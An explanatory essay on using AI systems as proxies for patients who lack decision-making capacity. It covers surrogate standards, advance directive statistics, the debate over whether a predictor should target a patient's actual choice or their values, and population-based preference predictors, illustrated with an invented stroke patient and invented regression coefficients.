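# AI as a Proxy for Patients Who Cannot Decide: Predicting Choices, Representing Values and Respecting Autonomy

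## How decisions are made for patients who cannot decide

An adult who understands a proposed treatment may accept or refuse it, and doctors must ordinarily respect that decision. Many patients cannot decide, for example because they are unconscious, delirious or too far into dementia to follow what a doctor tells them. Somebody else must then decide for them, and the usual rule is to choose what the patient would have chosen. Relatives often find this distressing, and they misjudge the patient's wishes in around a third of test cases, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026).

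Bioethicists have therefore asked whether a computer could help. Earlier proposals rely on statistics about what similar people say they would want. Newer ones would train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, on things the patient wrote. The term "AI proxy" covers both and means any AI system whose output stands in for an incapacitated patient's decision or helps someone work out what that decision would be.

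### Decision-making capacity

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular medical decision. A patient without it is incapacitated. *Admission to intensive care*, an article about very old patients, divides the ability into four parts: understanding, reasoning, appreciating consequences and expressing a choice. A patient can have some of these and lack others. For example, someone may repeat a doctor's explanation perfectly and still not accept that they have the illness.

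The word "particular" matters in this definition because a patient may be unable to weigh the risks of a heart operation but able to choose who should speak to the surgeon. According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005), English law also tests capacity for a particular matter at a particular time, and its loss may be partial or temporary. Capacity comes and goes in critically ill people, so doctors may have to assess it more than once.

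Incapacity is common in hospitals. *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity* (Lepping, Stanly and Turner, 2015) pooled 58 studies and found that 34% of patients in medical settings and 45% in psychiatric settings lacked capacity. *Does this patient have medical decision-making capacity?* (2011), a review of 43 studies that excluded patients with severe mental illness, found incapacity in 26% of medical inpatients and 2.8% of healthy elderly people. The margins of error on the two medical figures are wide (25% to 44% and 18% to 35%), so the share of medical patients who lack capacity can't be stated much more precisely than a quarter to a third.

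In the 2011 review, doctors recognized incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had it, which may help explain why ward records differ from research studies. *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients* (Gan, Riley and colleagues, 2023) followed 892 patients with an average age of nearly 83. Staff formally assessed the capacity of only 16% of them and found it lacking in 61% of those assessments, mostly in patients with delirium, a sudden confusion that illness can cause.

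### Surrogates, directives and planning

A surrogate is a person who makes decisions for a patient who cannot. The American Medical Association (AMA) tells doctors to look first for someone the patient appointed, and otherwise to turn to a relative or someone else close to the patient. David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, estimated in an interview with the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that only about 20% of people have named a surrogate. For everyone else, clinicians work down a legal list of next of kin, and the person at the top may never have discussed such decisions with the patient.

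An advance directive is a document in which a person with decision-making capacity prepares for losing it. One type names a surrogate. Another, often called a living will, states treatment wishes, such as no life support in a permanent vegetative state or life support in all circumstances. Definitions vary slightly, and the AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) also counts spoken instructions.

Advance care planning is the wider activity of discussing and recording one's goals and wishes for future care. The AMA's *Advance Care Planning* (2022) recommends it to people of any age and in any state of health, since anyone can lose capacity in an accident. Planning often produces a directive, but the conversations are also useful in themselves, because a daughter or family doctor may learn from them what the patient thinks about, say, living in a nursing home.

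### The order of standards

What should the surrogate go by? The accepted answer is an order of standards, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls the orthodox legal view. In the form most common in medical ethics it runs:

1. Follow the wishes that the patient expressed while they had capacity, in a directive or in planning conversations.
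2. If those wishes do not settle the matter, use substituted judgment: decide as the patient would have decided if able.
3. If nobody knows enough about the patient for that, or the patient never had capacity, use the best-interests standard: choose what would benefit the patient most.

The argument for this order starts with patients who can decide for themselves. Doctors must defer to such a patient's choices, even those they consider unwise, so respect for autonomy (a person's self-government) outranks concern for the person's good. According to this argument, it would be odd if a stroke reversed that ranking. The patient can no longer govern their own treatment, but others can still respect the autonomy the patient used to have. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, call this respect for former autonomy. Expressed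 wishes come first because they are the most direct evidence of what the patient wanted and, on some accounts, because a directive is itself a decision.

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate tries to reconstruct what the patient would choose. In *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) write that most clinical ethicists have found themselves asking, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" The AMA directs surrogates to answer this question using any preferences on record, the patient's views about how to live, how they told their own life story, and their attitudes toward sickness, suffering and particular procedures. The AMA's list gives no formula for combining these very different kinds of evidence.

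Under the best-interests standard, surrogates instead consider the pain a treatment would cause, the benefit it could bring, the impairments it might leave, and the quality of life as the patient would experience it. They have usually applied the standard by asking what a reasonable person would want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the standard does not require this generic approach, because what is good for someone depends partly on what that person cares about. English law requires whoever decides to act in the patient's best interests, and to consider the patient's past wishes, beliefs and values in working out what those are.

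Earp and colleagues argue that medical judgment alone often cannot settle which treatment a patient should receive. Frequently, one option offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one, and the choice depends on how this patient would weigh the two. A surrogate who gives up on substituted judgment may then find that the best-interests standard gives no clear answer either.

American courts first developed the order for patients who have permanently lost consciousness, and it is easiest to apply to them because they have no present wishes that could conflict with their earlier ones. It is much harder to apply to a person with dementia who once dreaded the condition and now enjoys the garden.

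### Why surrogates have so little to go on

Lin and Horowitz (2025), in *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences*, found that 31% of US adults have a living will or other advance directive. The share rises with age, from 44% of people in their sixties to 64% of those in their seventies and about eight in ten of the oldest. Illness seems to make much less difference. *Approximately one in three US adults completes any type of advance directive* (2017), a review covering almost 800,000 people, found that 38.2% of chronically ill people and 32.7% of healthy people had completed one. People with dementia are especially likely to need a directive, but they are less likely than others of their age to have made arrangements. Arellanes and Jacobson (2024), in *Differences in Advanced Care Planning by Level of Cognitive Impairment*, found that 54% of them had a living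 will or power of attorney, compared with 65% of older people with normal cognition.

Directives are far rarer in some other countries. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports a rate of 11.1%. In England, Spear, Little and colleagues (2024) surveyed people aged 55 and over for *Attitudes towards advance care planning amongst community-based older people in England* and found that 1% had completed an advance care plan. About 7% had put wishes in writing in any form, and 54% had not thought about their wishes. The most common reasons for writing nothing down were not wanting to think about it yet, being unable to predict the future, and trusting family or friends to step in.

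Directives can be a good deal more common among people who need them than in the population as a whole. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) examined 3,746 Americans who had died at 60 or older. Of these, 42.5% had needed treatment decisions near the end, 70.3% of that group lacked capacity, and 67.6% of those without capacity had a directive. About one in ten of all the people in the study therefore needed a decision, could not make it and had left no directive. Calling directives rare is too strong for older Americans, though it seems fair for younger people incapacitated by an accident and for most people in England or Korea.

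Even an existing directive may not help. McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) write in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* that living wills soon proved "too vague, or too particular" to influence care. An instruction against "heroic measures" does not specify which treatments count as heroic. An instruction against ventilators is clear, but the patient may have been thinking of being kept alive by a machine while dying, and the doctors may now be proposing a few days of breathing support for pneumonia. The geriatrician Diane Meier uses the pneumonia example in KFF Health News' *Many Still Sidestep End-Of-Life Care Planning, Study Finds*, and adds that people sometimes accept treatments in old age that they would have rejected when younger and healthier.

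The 2010 study is somewhat more encouraging. Among people who had requested limited care in their living wills, 83.2% received care consistent with that request, as did 97.1% of those who had requested comfort care. Only ten people had requested all care possible, and five of them received it. But many different courses of treatment would satisfy a request for limited care, so a patient can have a good directive that doesn't settle whether to perform a particular operation this week.

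Conversation fills some of the gap, though perhaps less than parents suppose. Lin and Horowitz found that 66% of parents aged 65 and over say they have told their adult children what medical care they would want, but only 50% of adults under 65 with a parent of that age say a parent has discussed it with them. The comparison is rough because the two groups do not come from the same families, but some of the talks that parents remember may have made little impression on their children.

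### An invented patient

Mrs. Petrie, an invented patient whose case illustrates the later arguments, is 72 and unconscious after a stroke. A ventilator is breathing for her through a tube in her mouth, which is a short-term arrangement. To keep her on a ventilator long term, her doctors would have to perform a tracheostomy, an operation that makes an opening through the neck into the windpipe. She has no advance directive, but she once wrote to her sister that she would hate to be dependent, and she was very afraid of surgery. Her two children disagree about what to do.

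Mrs. Petrie has no directive, which is typical in England but would put her in the minority of people in their seventies in the United States. Her children therefore have to attempt substituted judgment, using her fear and her remark about dependence as evidence. Both seem to count against treatment, but the fear is about the operation, which would soon be over, while the remark is about the life that might follow. It is unclear whether by dependence she meant needing a machine to breathe, needing her children to wash her, or needing anything from anyone for good. No one knows, either, whether she would have wanted her fear to decide such an important question.

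Her children could also ask what other people think. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which a majority of seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube to live, or needing care from others, as equal to or worse than death. That is some reason to suspect that Mrs. Petrie would refuse, but the study surveyed strangers, and a sizable minority of them may have answered differently.

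If the children cannot agree, the AMA advises the doctor to consult an ethics committee. A committee may calm the dispute, but it can't know what Mrs. Petrie would want any better than her family can.

### Three jobs for an AI proxy

An AI system could play more than one role in these decisions, and people who argue about "AI proxies" do not always mean the same one.

The system could *predict an answer* by using the facts of the case and some information about Mrs. Petrie to estimate how likely she would be to accept the tracheostomy. McElfresh and colleagues describe an imaginary product that does this, called CareDecider. In their example, a woman is in a coma after a car accident and has almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had told the system that she was strongly religious, and 97% of the strongly religious people in its database wanted life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances.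 CareDecider infers from this and other factors, with 94% confidence, that she would want doctors to keep her alive.

It could *represent what the patient cares about*. The output would describe how much independence meant to Mrs. Petrie, what sort of dependence she dreaded, and how much she feared surgery. This description might point to an answer or leave the matter open, and her children could argue with it, which they cannot do with a percentage. The personalized system that Earp and colleagues propose would combine this with prediction by encoding the patient's preferences and values and forecasting the choice from them.

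An AI could instead make the decision itself. CareDecider's users sign a legal form that appoints the software as their healthcare proxy, a role that a spouse or child would normally hold. In a weaker version that Wendler described to Kusterbeck, the doctor tells the family that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team will follow the prediction unless the family has reason to believe otherwise.

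Doing one of these jobs well does not qualify a system for the others. A system might correctly predict Mrs. Petrie's refusal without representing her reasons, or describe her values well without being able to predict which would have decided her choice. However accurate a system is, its accuracy does not give it the right to decide for her, just as knowing Mrs. Petrie best does not make a sister her legal surrogate. That right has to come from the patient or the law.

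The same technology can also be used without filling any of the three roles. McElfresh and colleagues imagine a second product, PrefList, whose underlying model might be identical to CareDecider's. It only chooses questions for people who still have capacity. For instance, a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission has to consider whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then if he had a month. His doctors later see only his answers, with no prediction. It is too late for PrefList to help Mrs. Petrie, but Funer and Hempeler would like as much effort to go into tools like it as into prediction, so that fewer families have to guess.

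## What the proxy is supposed to find: a choice, a preference or a set of values

Under substituted judgment, a proxy tries to make the decision the patient would have made if able. "What the patient would have wanted" can mean several things, and a system that is good at finding one of them will sometimes be wrong about another. Relatives tend to treat it as one question with one answer to discover, and someone building an AI proxy could easily do the same.

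*Clarifying substituted judgement* (Phillips and Wendler, 2014) traces the substituted judgment standard to English property cases of the early nineteenth century. Courts could spend the money of a person who had lost capacity only for that person's benefit, even if a relative was in need and the owner would clearly have helped. Judges got around this rule by asking what the owner would have done. According to *The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007), judges wavered between what any reasonable person in that position would do and what this particular person would do. American courts brought the idea into medicine in the 1960s and 1970s, and the version that prevailed requires surrogates to make the decision this patient would have made, without specifying what state of mind they should imagine the patient in.

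### Four targets

Take a patient who needs antibiotics through a drip and has always avoided needles. Someone deciding for her could be looking for any of these:

1. **The actual choice.** What would she say if she woke up for five minutes, able to decide, and a doctor asked her? Her fears, moods and misunderstandings all count, because they would have shaped her answer. She would probably say no.
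2. **The informed choice.** What would she say if she had the facts right, had time to think and was under no pressure from anyone? A mistaken belief that the drip must stay in for months would no longer affect the answer, but a fear that survives the facts would.
3. **The best fit with her values.** Which option best serves the lasting commitments she would give as reasons for a choice? If she wants above all to see her grandchildren grow up, and has nothing against needles except terror, the answer is the drip.
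4. **The endorsed life.** Which option belongs to the life she wanted to lead, considering what she thought of her own desires and habits?

The third and fourth targets usually lead to the same treatment, but they differ when people hold a value they wish they didn't. A proud man may have put self-reliance first all his life and consider this his worst fault. Self-reliance would come first in a list of his commitments but count for much less in a description of the life he endorsed.

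A stated preference is the answer a person gives when a researcher asks about an imagined illness. It is evidence about all four targets, but it is not the same as any of them. Because it is the easiest thing to collect, people can easily mistake it for the target.

### Schwan's question

The personal predictor is a proposed system that would model one patient from data about that patient. In a 2024 commentary on it, Schwan asked whether the system should predict the choice the patient would make or find the choice most consistent with the patient's values and fundamental commitments. Earp and colleagues replied in 2026 that it should do the second, because they do not want to reproduce a decision that comes from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing emotional state. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles prevented them from consenting to intravenous medicine while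 they had capacity. Earp and colleagues argue that doctors should not withhold the medicine now just because of that fear.

This seems right for the case they chose, particularly if the patient is unconscious and won't feel the needle. But it does not fit everything the group has written about the system. In the original proposal, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), the outputs are the patient's treatment preferences, their preferences about how others make the decision, and how certain and strong these preferences are. In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons* (2025), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues write that the system would infer underlying values and preferences and "on that basis" predict which option the patient would choose. They add that it aims at deeper values rather than surface choices. For most patients, predicting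 the choice and finding the option that fits their values give the same answer, since people usually choose in line with what they care about. For the needle patient the two conflict, because a good prediction of the choice is "no drip" even though the drip fits the patient's values.

Broström's distinction between measures and tools may reconcile them. A measure determines whether a decision was right, while a tool helps people reach one. Predicting the patient's choice could be a useful tool even if the measure is how well the decision fits the patient's values. Phillips and Wendler take a similar position, calling "what would the patient choose?" a rule of thumb that works in many cases. Someone still has to notice when the rule fails, and an output of only "87% likely to refuse" would not help with that.

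### The endorsed life approach

Phillips and Wendler give the fullest argument for setting aside the needle patient's refusals. They say surrogates should choose the treatment that best serves the kind of life the patient wanted to lead, including the effect the patient hoped to have on other people. Wendler also co-wrote the 2026 reply, and the group said in 2025 that its proposal shares a core idea with this approach.

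They distinguish two meanings of respecting autonomy. The first is leaving competent adults free to make their own decisions, even unwise ones or ones that conflict with their own values. Nobody can do this for an unconscious patient who left no instructions. If hospital staff left a crash victim untreated on a trolley, they would not be interfering with any choice of the victim's, but they would not be respecting one either. The second is helping people carry out their own plans for their lives. This remains possible after a patient loses capacity, because the patient had real values and plans, and others can act on them without guessing at an imaginary decision.

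The 2014 article gives two versions of the needle case. In one, the patient avoided injections because she believed on religious grounds that invasive procedures violate something sacred, so the surrogate has a strong moral reason to decline the antibiotics. In the other, she avoided them out of a fear that she regretted and considered baseless but could never overcome, so her past refusals give the surrogate no reason to decline. The right decision depends on what she thought about her own refusals, which doctors seldom write down, so her medical record might look identical in both versions.

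Phillips and Wendler contrast this with Daniel Brudney's earlier proposal that surrogates should, among other considerations, try to continue the life the patient actually led. They describe a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions and ignored their interests. He always regretted it afterwards and apologized. A surrogate who continued the life he led would ignore his family's interests again, whereas one who followed the life he endorsed would take them into account.

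The approach also allows for questions with no single right answer. A person's values rarely determine which of five favorite restaurants to visit, and they may not determine which of two reasonable treatments to have. In that case, a surrogate can choose either treatment. An AI proxy with this target would need to be able to report a tie, because a system that always names one best option would sometimes rank options that the patient's values do not rank.

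Even when it is clear what a patient would choose, that choice may deserve more weight for some patients than for others. Moore and colleagues discuss a more recent article in which Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith rejects blood transfusion. One has been devout for many years, while the other is a recent convert who is not particularly devout and has already belonged to several religions. Both would refuse blood, but Brudney thinks the refusal should count for much less in the second case. He would ask how coherent the patient's values were, both over time and at any one time, how far the patient affirmed them on reflection, and how committed the patient was to them. A system that only predicted choices could give the same output for both patients.

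"Best fit with values" is also ambiguous, because one can respect a person's values or treat them as one part of what is good for that person. Phillips and Wendler illustrate the difference by comparing their endorsed life approach with Sulmasy and Snyder's substituted interests model, in which surrogates choose what is best for the patient in light of the patient's values. Under the substituted interests model, a young Jehovah's Witness with decades to live might receive a transfusion and an old one might not, whereas under the endorsed life approach neither should. Anyone designing a proxy to serve a patient's values would have to decide whether extra years of life may outweigh those values.

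### Who decides which wishes are lapses?

If a proxy is designed to represent a patient's values, it will sometimes contradict what the patient would have said, so its designers need a rule for which wishes to set aside. A rule that sets aside irrational wishes is dangerous, because a refusal can easily look irrational to a doctor who is convinced the treatment is worthwhile.

Phillips and Wendler in effect treat a fear as a lapse if the patient disowned it. This is the best rule available because it does not depend on anyone else's opinion about which fears are sensible. But most people never record what they think of their fears. A woman who was terrified of surgery and said nothing more about it may have been ashamed of her terror, or may have thought it reasonable at her age.

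For such patients, the result depends on the proxy's default. A values-based proxy will mostly reproduce the actual choice if it counts every wish the patient didn't disown. If it instead ignores fears the patient never endorsed, it will override many refusals solely on its designers' authority. Neither default is neutral. Death can't be reversed, which is a reason to treat while the evidence is thin, but treatment may also commit a patient to months of the life they dreaded.

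Agreeing to treatment can also be a lapse. Some patients say yes to everything because they can't bear to disappoint their children. A system that overrode frightened refusals but never these acceptances would push patients toward treatment in the name of their own values. Developers could check for this by comparing how often the system overrides refusals and acceptances.

It is also awkward that doctors must accept the needle patient's refusal of the drip while she has capacity, however frightened she is, but her refusal no longer stops them the next day, when she is unconscious. Phillips and Wendler themselves object to letting the family's preferences take over once a patient loses capacity, because the patient's values would then govern treatment one day and not the next. They can reply that on their view the patient's values matter on both days, and that she has lost only the freedom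 to act against them.

The reply is convincing when applied to a general habit of avoiding needles. It is much less convincing if on Monday she was refusing this particular drip, because she has then expressed a wish, and Phillips and Wendler accept that expressed wishes come before substituted judgment. Much may therefore depend on whether "declined IV" in her notes records an instruction for the future or only how she felt that afternoon.

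### What does the imagined patient know and feel?

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) raise a more basic objection in *What the patient would have decided*. They argue that the substituted judgment standard, as usually stated, is "indeterminate in content" because it does not specify how competent the imagined patient is, what outlook they have, or what the circumstances of the decision are. Without these details, there is no definite answer to what the patient would have decided.

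Broström's thesis lists several ways of filling them in. A surrogate could imagine the patient as they were when they last had capacity, at their most capable, or deciding under favorable conditions. The surrogate could also ask what would be in character for the patient. Mrs. Petrie on the morning of her stroke, worn out by a bad winter, might refuse an operation that she would have accepted at fifty.

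Even if Mrs. Petrie's children knew everything about her, they would still have to choose which version of her to consult. More training data will not solve this problem for an AI proxy, because even a model that predicted her answer under every set of conditions would leave open which answer to follow.

Philosophers have also raised a more technical puzzle. If a stroke patient had capacity, she presumably wouldn't have had the stroke, and a healthy woman has no use for stroke treatment. Some have tried to repair the standard with the theory of possible worlds, which analyzes "would have" statements by comparing ways things could have been. Roughly, surrogates would consider the situation most like the real one in which the patient can decide about her real condition. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that this may get around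 the puzzle. The theory doesn't make it easier to choose a target, though, because the situation most like the real one presumably includes her fear of surgery. The method therefore gives the actual choice, and whether surrogates ought to follow that choice is a moral question.

The objection is most damaging to the first two targets, which both rely on an imagined decision. The informed choice target specifies some conditions of that decision but leaves others vague. For example, it is unclear whether being informed includes knowing what it is like to live with a tube in one's neck, which few people can know beforehand. The objection applies less to the other two targets, which start from values the patient really had, but someone must still say how those values weigh against one another and what date they should be taken from.

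Broström himself draws a more radical conclusion. He suggests that we ask what a patient would have decided in order to show respect by taking the patient's perspective seriously, and that an honest mistake about the answer does the patient no moral harm. If so, a few extra points of accuracy from an AI proxy would matter less than its supporters think. He admits that this view is more plausible for patients in a persistent vegetative state than for those who will recover. A patient who wakes up to find that her family guessed wrong may well disagree that the mistake did her no moral harm.

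#### The dispositional choice account

In *Substituted decision making and the dispositional choice account*, Andersson and Johansson rely even more heavily on an imagined choice. A disposition is a fact about what something would do under certain conditions. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On their account, a temporarily unconscious patient has "dispositional choices", the choices she would make if she were conscious and capable. Her past statements and decisions matter only as evidence of these choices.

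Andersson and Johansson reach this view by asking how an unconscious person can have interests. They think the least puzzling explanation is that she would respond well or badly to what is happening if she were aware of it, and will do so when she becomes aware. If such facts are enough to give her interests, they argue, similar facts are enough to give her choices. Because this doesn't require her to have been conscious before, they extend substituted judgment to premature babies, for whom the usual order of standards allows only the best-interests standard. An obvious objection is that one could also ask what a mouse or a fork would choose if it became conscious. They answer that their account covers only human beings who will be conscious later.

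For an adult with a known history, the account comes close to the informed choice. Andersson and Johansson describe reconstructing what she would choose if she were competent, remembered her past preferences, had full information and fully understood what living with each outcome would be like. The account is much less convincing for a newborn, who could grow into many different adults who would choose differently. Nothing about the baby now determines which adult's choice to use, so the problem is more than finding out what the baby would choose, which is how Andersson and Johansson treat it.

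In one of Andersson and Johansson's examples, a surrogate recommends withdrawing treatment from a premature baby with Down syndrome, severe disabilities and chronic pain, on the ground that the baby would choose not to live such a life. The baby has never expressed such a wish, so the surrogate could easily rely on their own opinion of disability instead of evidence. Andersson and Johansson hope that picturing the patient as a chooser will help surrogates keep their own views out of the decision, and they say that this needs empirical study. A personal predictor would have nothing to learn from in such a case. Their account also leaves out patients who will never regain consciousness, the group for whom American courts first worked out the order of standards.

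### Mrs. Petrie's four answers

Suppose Mrs. Petrie's doctors think that with a tracheostomy she has a fair chance of leaving the ventilator within a few months. She would probably be able to talk and recognize her family, but she would need help washing and dressing for the rest of her life.

*The actual choice* is probably refusal. If she woke up and a surgeon described cutting into her neck, she would very likely decide out of fear.

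*The informed choice* depends on why she is afraid. She may believe that a tracheostomy is always permanent and that she would never speak again. A doctor could explain that the opening can often close once a patient breathes unaided, and that many patients are able to speak. She would then accept if those false beliefs were the main reason for her fear, but she could understand the explanation and still refuse if she is afraid of the surgery itself.

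*The best fit with her values* excludes her fear, so her letter to her sister becomes the main evidence. If by "dependent" she meant attached to a machine, the operation is her best way of avoiding dependence. If she meant having her children wash her, the operation would lead to what she hated, and the answer is again refusal, this time because she would need that care and not because of her fear.

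*The endorsed life* may depend on something only one relative remembers. Suppose Mrs. Petrie's daughter recalls that her mother had nursed her own mother, who resented all help, and that Mrs. Petrie often said she hoped to be less proud when she needed care herself. Her hatred of dependence then looks like a trait she wanted to outgrow, and the answer is to operate.

If we fill in the details in one plausible way, the four answers are refusal, acceptance, refusal and acceptance. This may explain why the children disagree. A son who relies on the letter and a daughter who relies on the remark about pride could agree on every fact about their mother but be answering different questions. A proxy that reported a 78% chance of refusal would appear to support the son, but it would not address the source of their disagreement.

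### Data and tests for each target

| Target | Data to learn from | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Actual choice | Real medical decisions, including hasty and frightened ones | Compare predictions with what patients decide soon afterwards, while they still have capacity |
| Informed choice | Answers that people give after an explanation, a check of their understanding and time to reconsider | Compare predictions with new answers collected in the same way |
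| Best fit with values | People's accounts of what matters to them and what they would give up for it | Ask them whether the recommended option serves those commitments |
| Endorsed life | Regrets, apologies, hopes, and comments on their own past choices | Show them the system's description of the life they want and ask whether they stand by its recommendation, especially where it overrules a fear |

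The 2024 proposal lists many possible sources of training data, including health records, questionnaires, emails, social media activity and purchasing histories. These sources are evidence of different things. Someone who has bought cigarettes every week for twenty years will probably buy them next week, but if their emails are full of attempts to quit, the purchases are poor evidence of the life they want. The proposal would let developers give more weight to medically relevant material during training, but even highly relevant material can describe behavior that the patient regretted.

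Researchers usually test substituted judgment by asking people what treatment they would want in an imagined illness and checking whether a relative or a program can guess the answer. Broström argues that this method cannot show whether anyone is good at it. A healthy woman's answer is her current preference about an imagined situation, but substituted judgment requires the preference she would have in a different situation, which nobody can observe. If surrogates should instead look for a decision made under favorable conditions, her answer may still be a poor guide, because she may have misunderstood the question or hardly thought about it. The studies therefore don't rule out that surrogates who guess such answers badly are better at finding the decision that matters.

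Earp and colleagues agree that no method can fully confirm what an incapacitated patient would have wanted. They still propose comparing how well relatives and AI systems predict stated preferences. They also propose studying people who are about to lose capacity, interviewing them beforehand and, if possible, again after they recover. The second interviews would be valuable, but they would leave out everyone who died, including patients who died because doctors withheld treatment. Earp and colleagues also note that illness may have changed the people who survive.

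These comparisons are a reasonable way to choose between imperfect methods, but they don't measure what Earp and colleagues accepted as the target in their answer to Schwan. A test might include 100 people, ten of whom have a fear of needles that they regret. Those ten say they would refuse a drip, and the other 90 answer in line with their values. A system that always chose the option that best fit each person's values would recommend the drip for those ten and score 90%. A system that predicted everyone's stated choice, including the ten refusals, would score 100%, so developers who trained for the highest score would end up with that system.

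## Predicting from the answers of similar people

Stated preferences are imperfect evidence of what an incapacitated patient would have wanted, but researchers can collect thousands of them. The population predictor, known in the literature as the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP or P3), is a statistical model that infers one patient's preference from the stated preferences of similar people. It can produce an estimate even for a patient who never said anything about treatment, as long as someone can supply a few facts such as age and sex.

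### From survey answers to a probability

Building and using a population predictor takes five steps:

1. Researchers describe imagined medical cases to a large number of people and ask which treatments they would want.
2. They record each person's traits, such as age, sex, education and religion.
3. A computer fits a model that links the traits to the answers.
4. When a patient loses capacity, a doctor enters the patient's traits and medical situation.
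5. The model returns the probability that the patient would accept the treatment.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) gives the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. Someone must decide whether she should go into intensive care. The predictor would compare her with thousands of demographically similar people who had said what they would choose.

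Surveys rarely include enough people who match the patient to make a prediction by simply counting their answers. *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the answers of 1,430 people in Switzerland aged 58 and over. Among other traits, the team recorded sex, age group, education, language region, health, whether people lived with a partner and whether they prayed. These seven traits, as the team categorized them, make 648 combinations, which leaves an average of about two respondents for each. A model can make predictions despite this shortage by estimating the effect of each trait from everybody who has it and then adding the effects together. This assumes that being a woman, say, matters as much at 80 as at 60, unless the developers add terms for such combinations.

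The standard formula for a yes-or-no answer is logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of accepting the treatment, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Each x is 1 if the person has a particular trait and 0 if not. Each x has a coefficient b, which is positive if people with the trait tend to accept and negative if they tend to refuse, and b₀ is the value of the sum z for someone with none of the traits. The sum can be any number, and the formula turns it into a probability between 0 and 1, with z = 0 giving 50%. To fit the model, the computer searches for the coefficients that make people's actual answers most probable.

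Suppose researchers had asked thousands of people whether they would accept a tracheostomy in Mrs. Petrie's situation, and that Mrs. Petrie is a widow who sometimes prays. The coefficients here are invented.

| Item | Coefficient (invented) | Mrs. Petrie's x | Added to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | +0.8 | – | +0.8 |
| Woman | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Aged 70 or over | −0.8 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Lives without a partner | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |
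| Prays at least sometimes | +0.3 | 1 | +0.3 |
| Total | | | −0.6 |

The model's probability that Mrs. Petrie would accept the operation is then 1 / (1 + e^0.6) = 1 / 2.82, or about 35%. If her husband were still alive, z would be −0.2 and the probability would be 45%, even if her views were the same. Her fear of surgery and the letter to her sister make no difference, because the survey did not ask about either.

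Vilpert and colleagues fitted a probit model, a close relative of this formula, to real answers. They asked people whether they would want to be resuscitated if their heart or breathing stopped, and 58.6% said yes. With the other traits held constant, women were 11.2 percentage points less likely than men to want resuscitation. People aged 75 and over were 20.4 points less likely than those aged 58 to 64, and people without a partner were 8.2 points less likely than people with one. Higher education raised the probability by 10.3 points compared with basic schooling, and praying at least sometimes raised it by 5.6. Having children made almost no difference. Living in the Italian-speaking region had the largest effect, a rise of 24.8 points, but only 48 respondents lived there, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 34.

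These differences between groups are substantial, but none is nearly enough on its own to establish what a particular person wants. The medical situation can matter far more. When the same respondents imagined that doctors thought them very unlikely to regain their mental capacity, 92.2% chose to forgo treatment that would only prolong their life. A model fitted to the resuscitation question would therefore be badly wrong about the question on prolonging life. Mrs. Petrie's decision resembles neither, so developers would need to ask people about tracheostomies or assume something about how answers carry over from one treatment to another.

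### From one rule to the autonomy algorithm

The idea dates from 2007, when Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler described a "population-based treatment indicator" in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease develops pneumonia. His doctor enters these facts and learns what share of similar people would want antibiotics.

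They did not have the data to build this, so the version they tested did not use the patient's characteristics. It predicted that every patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The team applied this rule to imagined cases from earlier studies of surrogates. It matched the patients' own answers 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates who knew the patients.

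A rule that contains nothing about the individual patient tied with the relatives, which reflects poorly on them, but the test was easy. Surrogates had been right only about 68% of the time across all the earlier studies, and Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the cases they could use were easier than the rest, since many involved coma or the patient's current health. Some cases also gave the prognosis only in words such as "unlikely", so the team treated gloomy wording as a prediction of refusal and hopeful wording as a prediction of acceptance. The result is good evidence that most people agree about extreme cases, but much weaker evidence about cases in between. For Mrs. Petrie, the rule predicts acceptance because she would probably be able to think and talk afterwards. It ignores the cut in her neck and the help she would need with washing, although Shalowitz and colleagues point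 out that invasive procedures and serious disability both make people less willing to accept treatment.

Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a full proposal in 2014. According to Funer and Hempeler, the pair wanted large surveys to record people's demographic details, their physical, psychological and social condition, their general attitudes and values, relevant personal experiences, and their preferences in imagined cases. Rid and Wendler suggested several uses for the resulting probability, from a topic to discuss with the family to a strong default. Earp and colleagues, who now include both Rid and Wendler, describe the proposal more narrowly, as prediction from demographic information. The difference matters because critics often accuse the population predictor of ignoring patients' values. Survey designers can ask about values as easily as about age, but the survey won't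 record anything they didn't think to ask about.

In 2018 Lamanna and Byrne proposed an "autonomy algorithm" that would use a person's existing health records and social media activity, such as the posts they have liked, to estimate how likely they would be to consent to a given treatment. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) mentions evidence that programs with access only to Facebook likes can predict someone's personality traits better than a spouse can.

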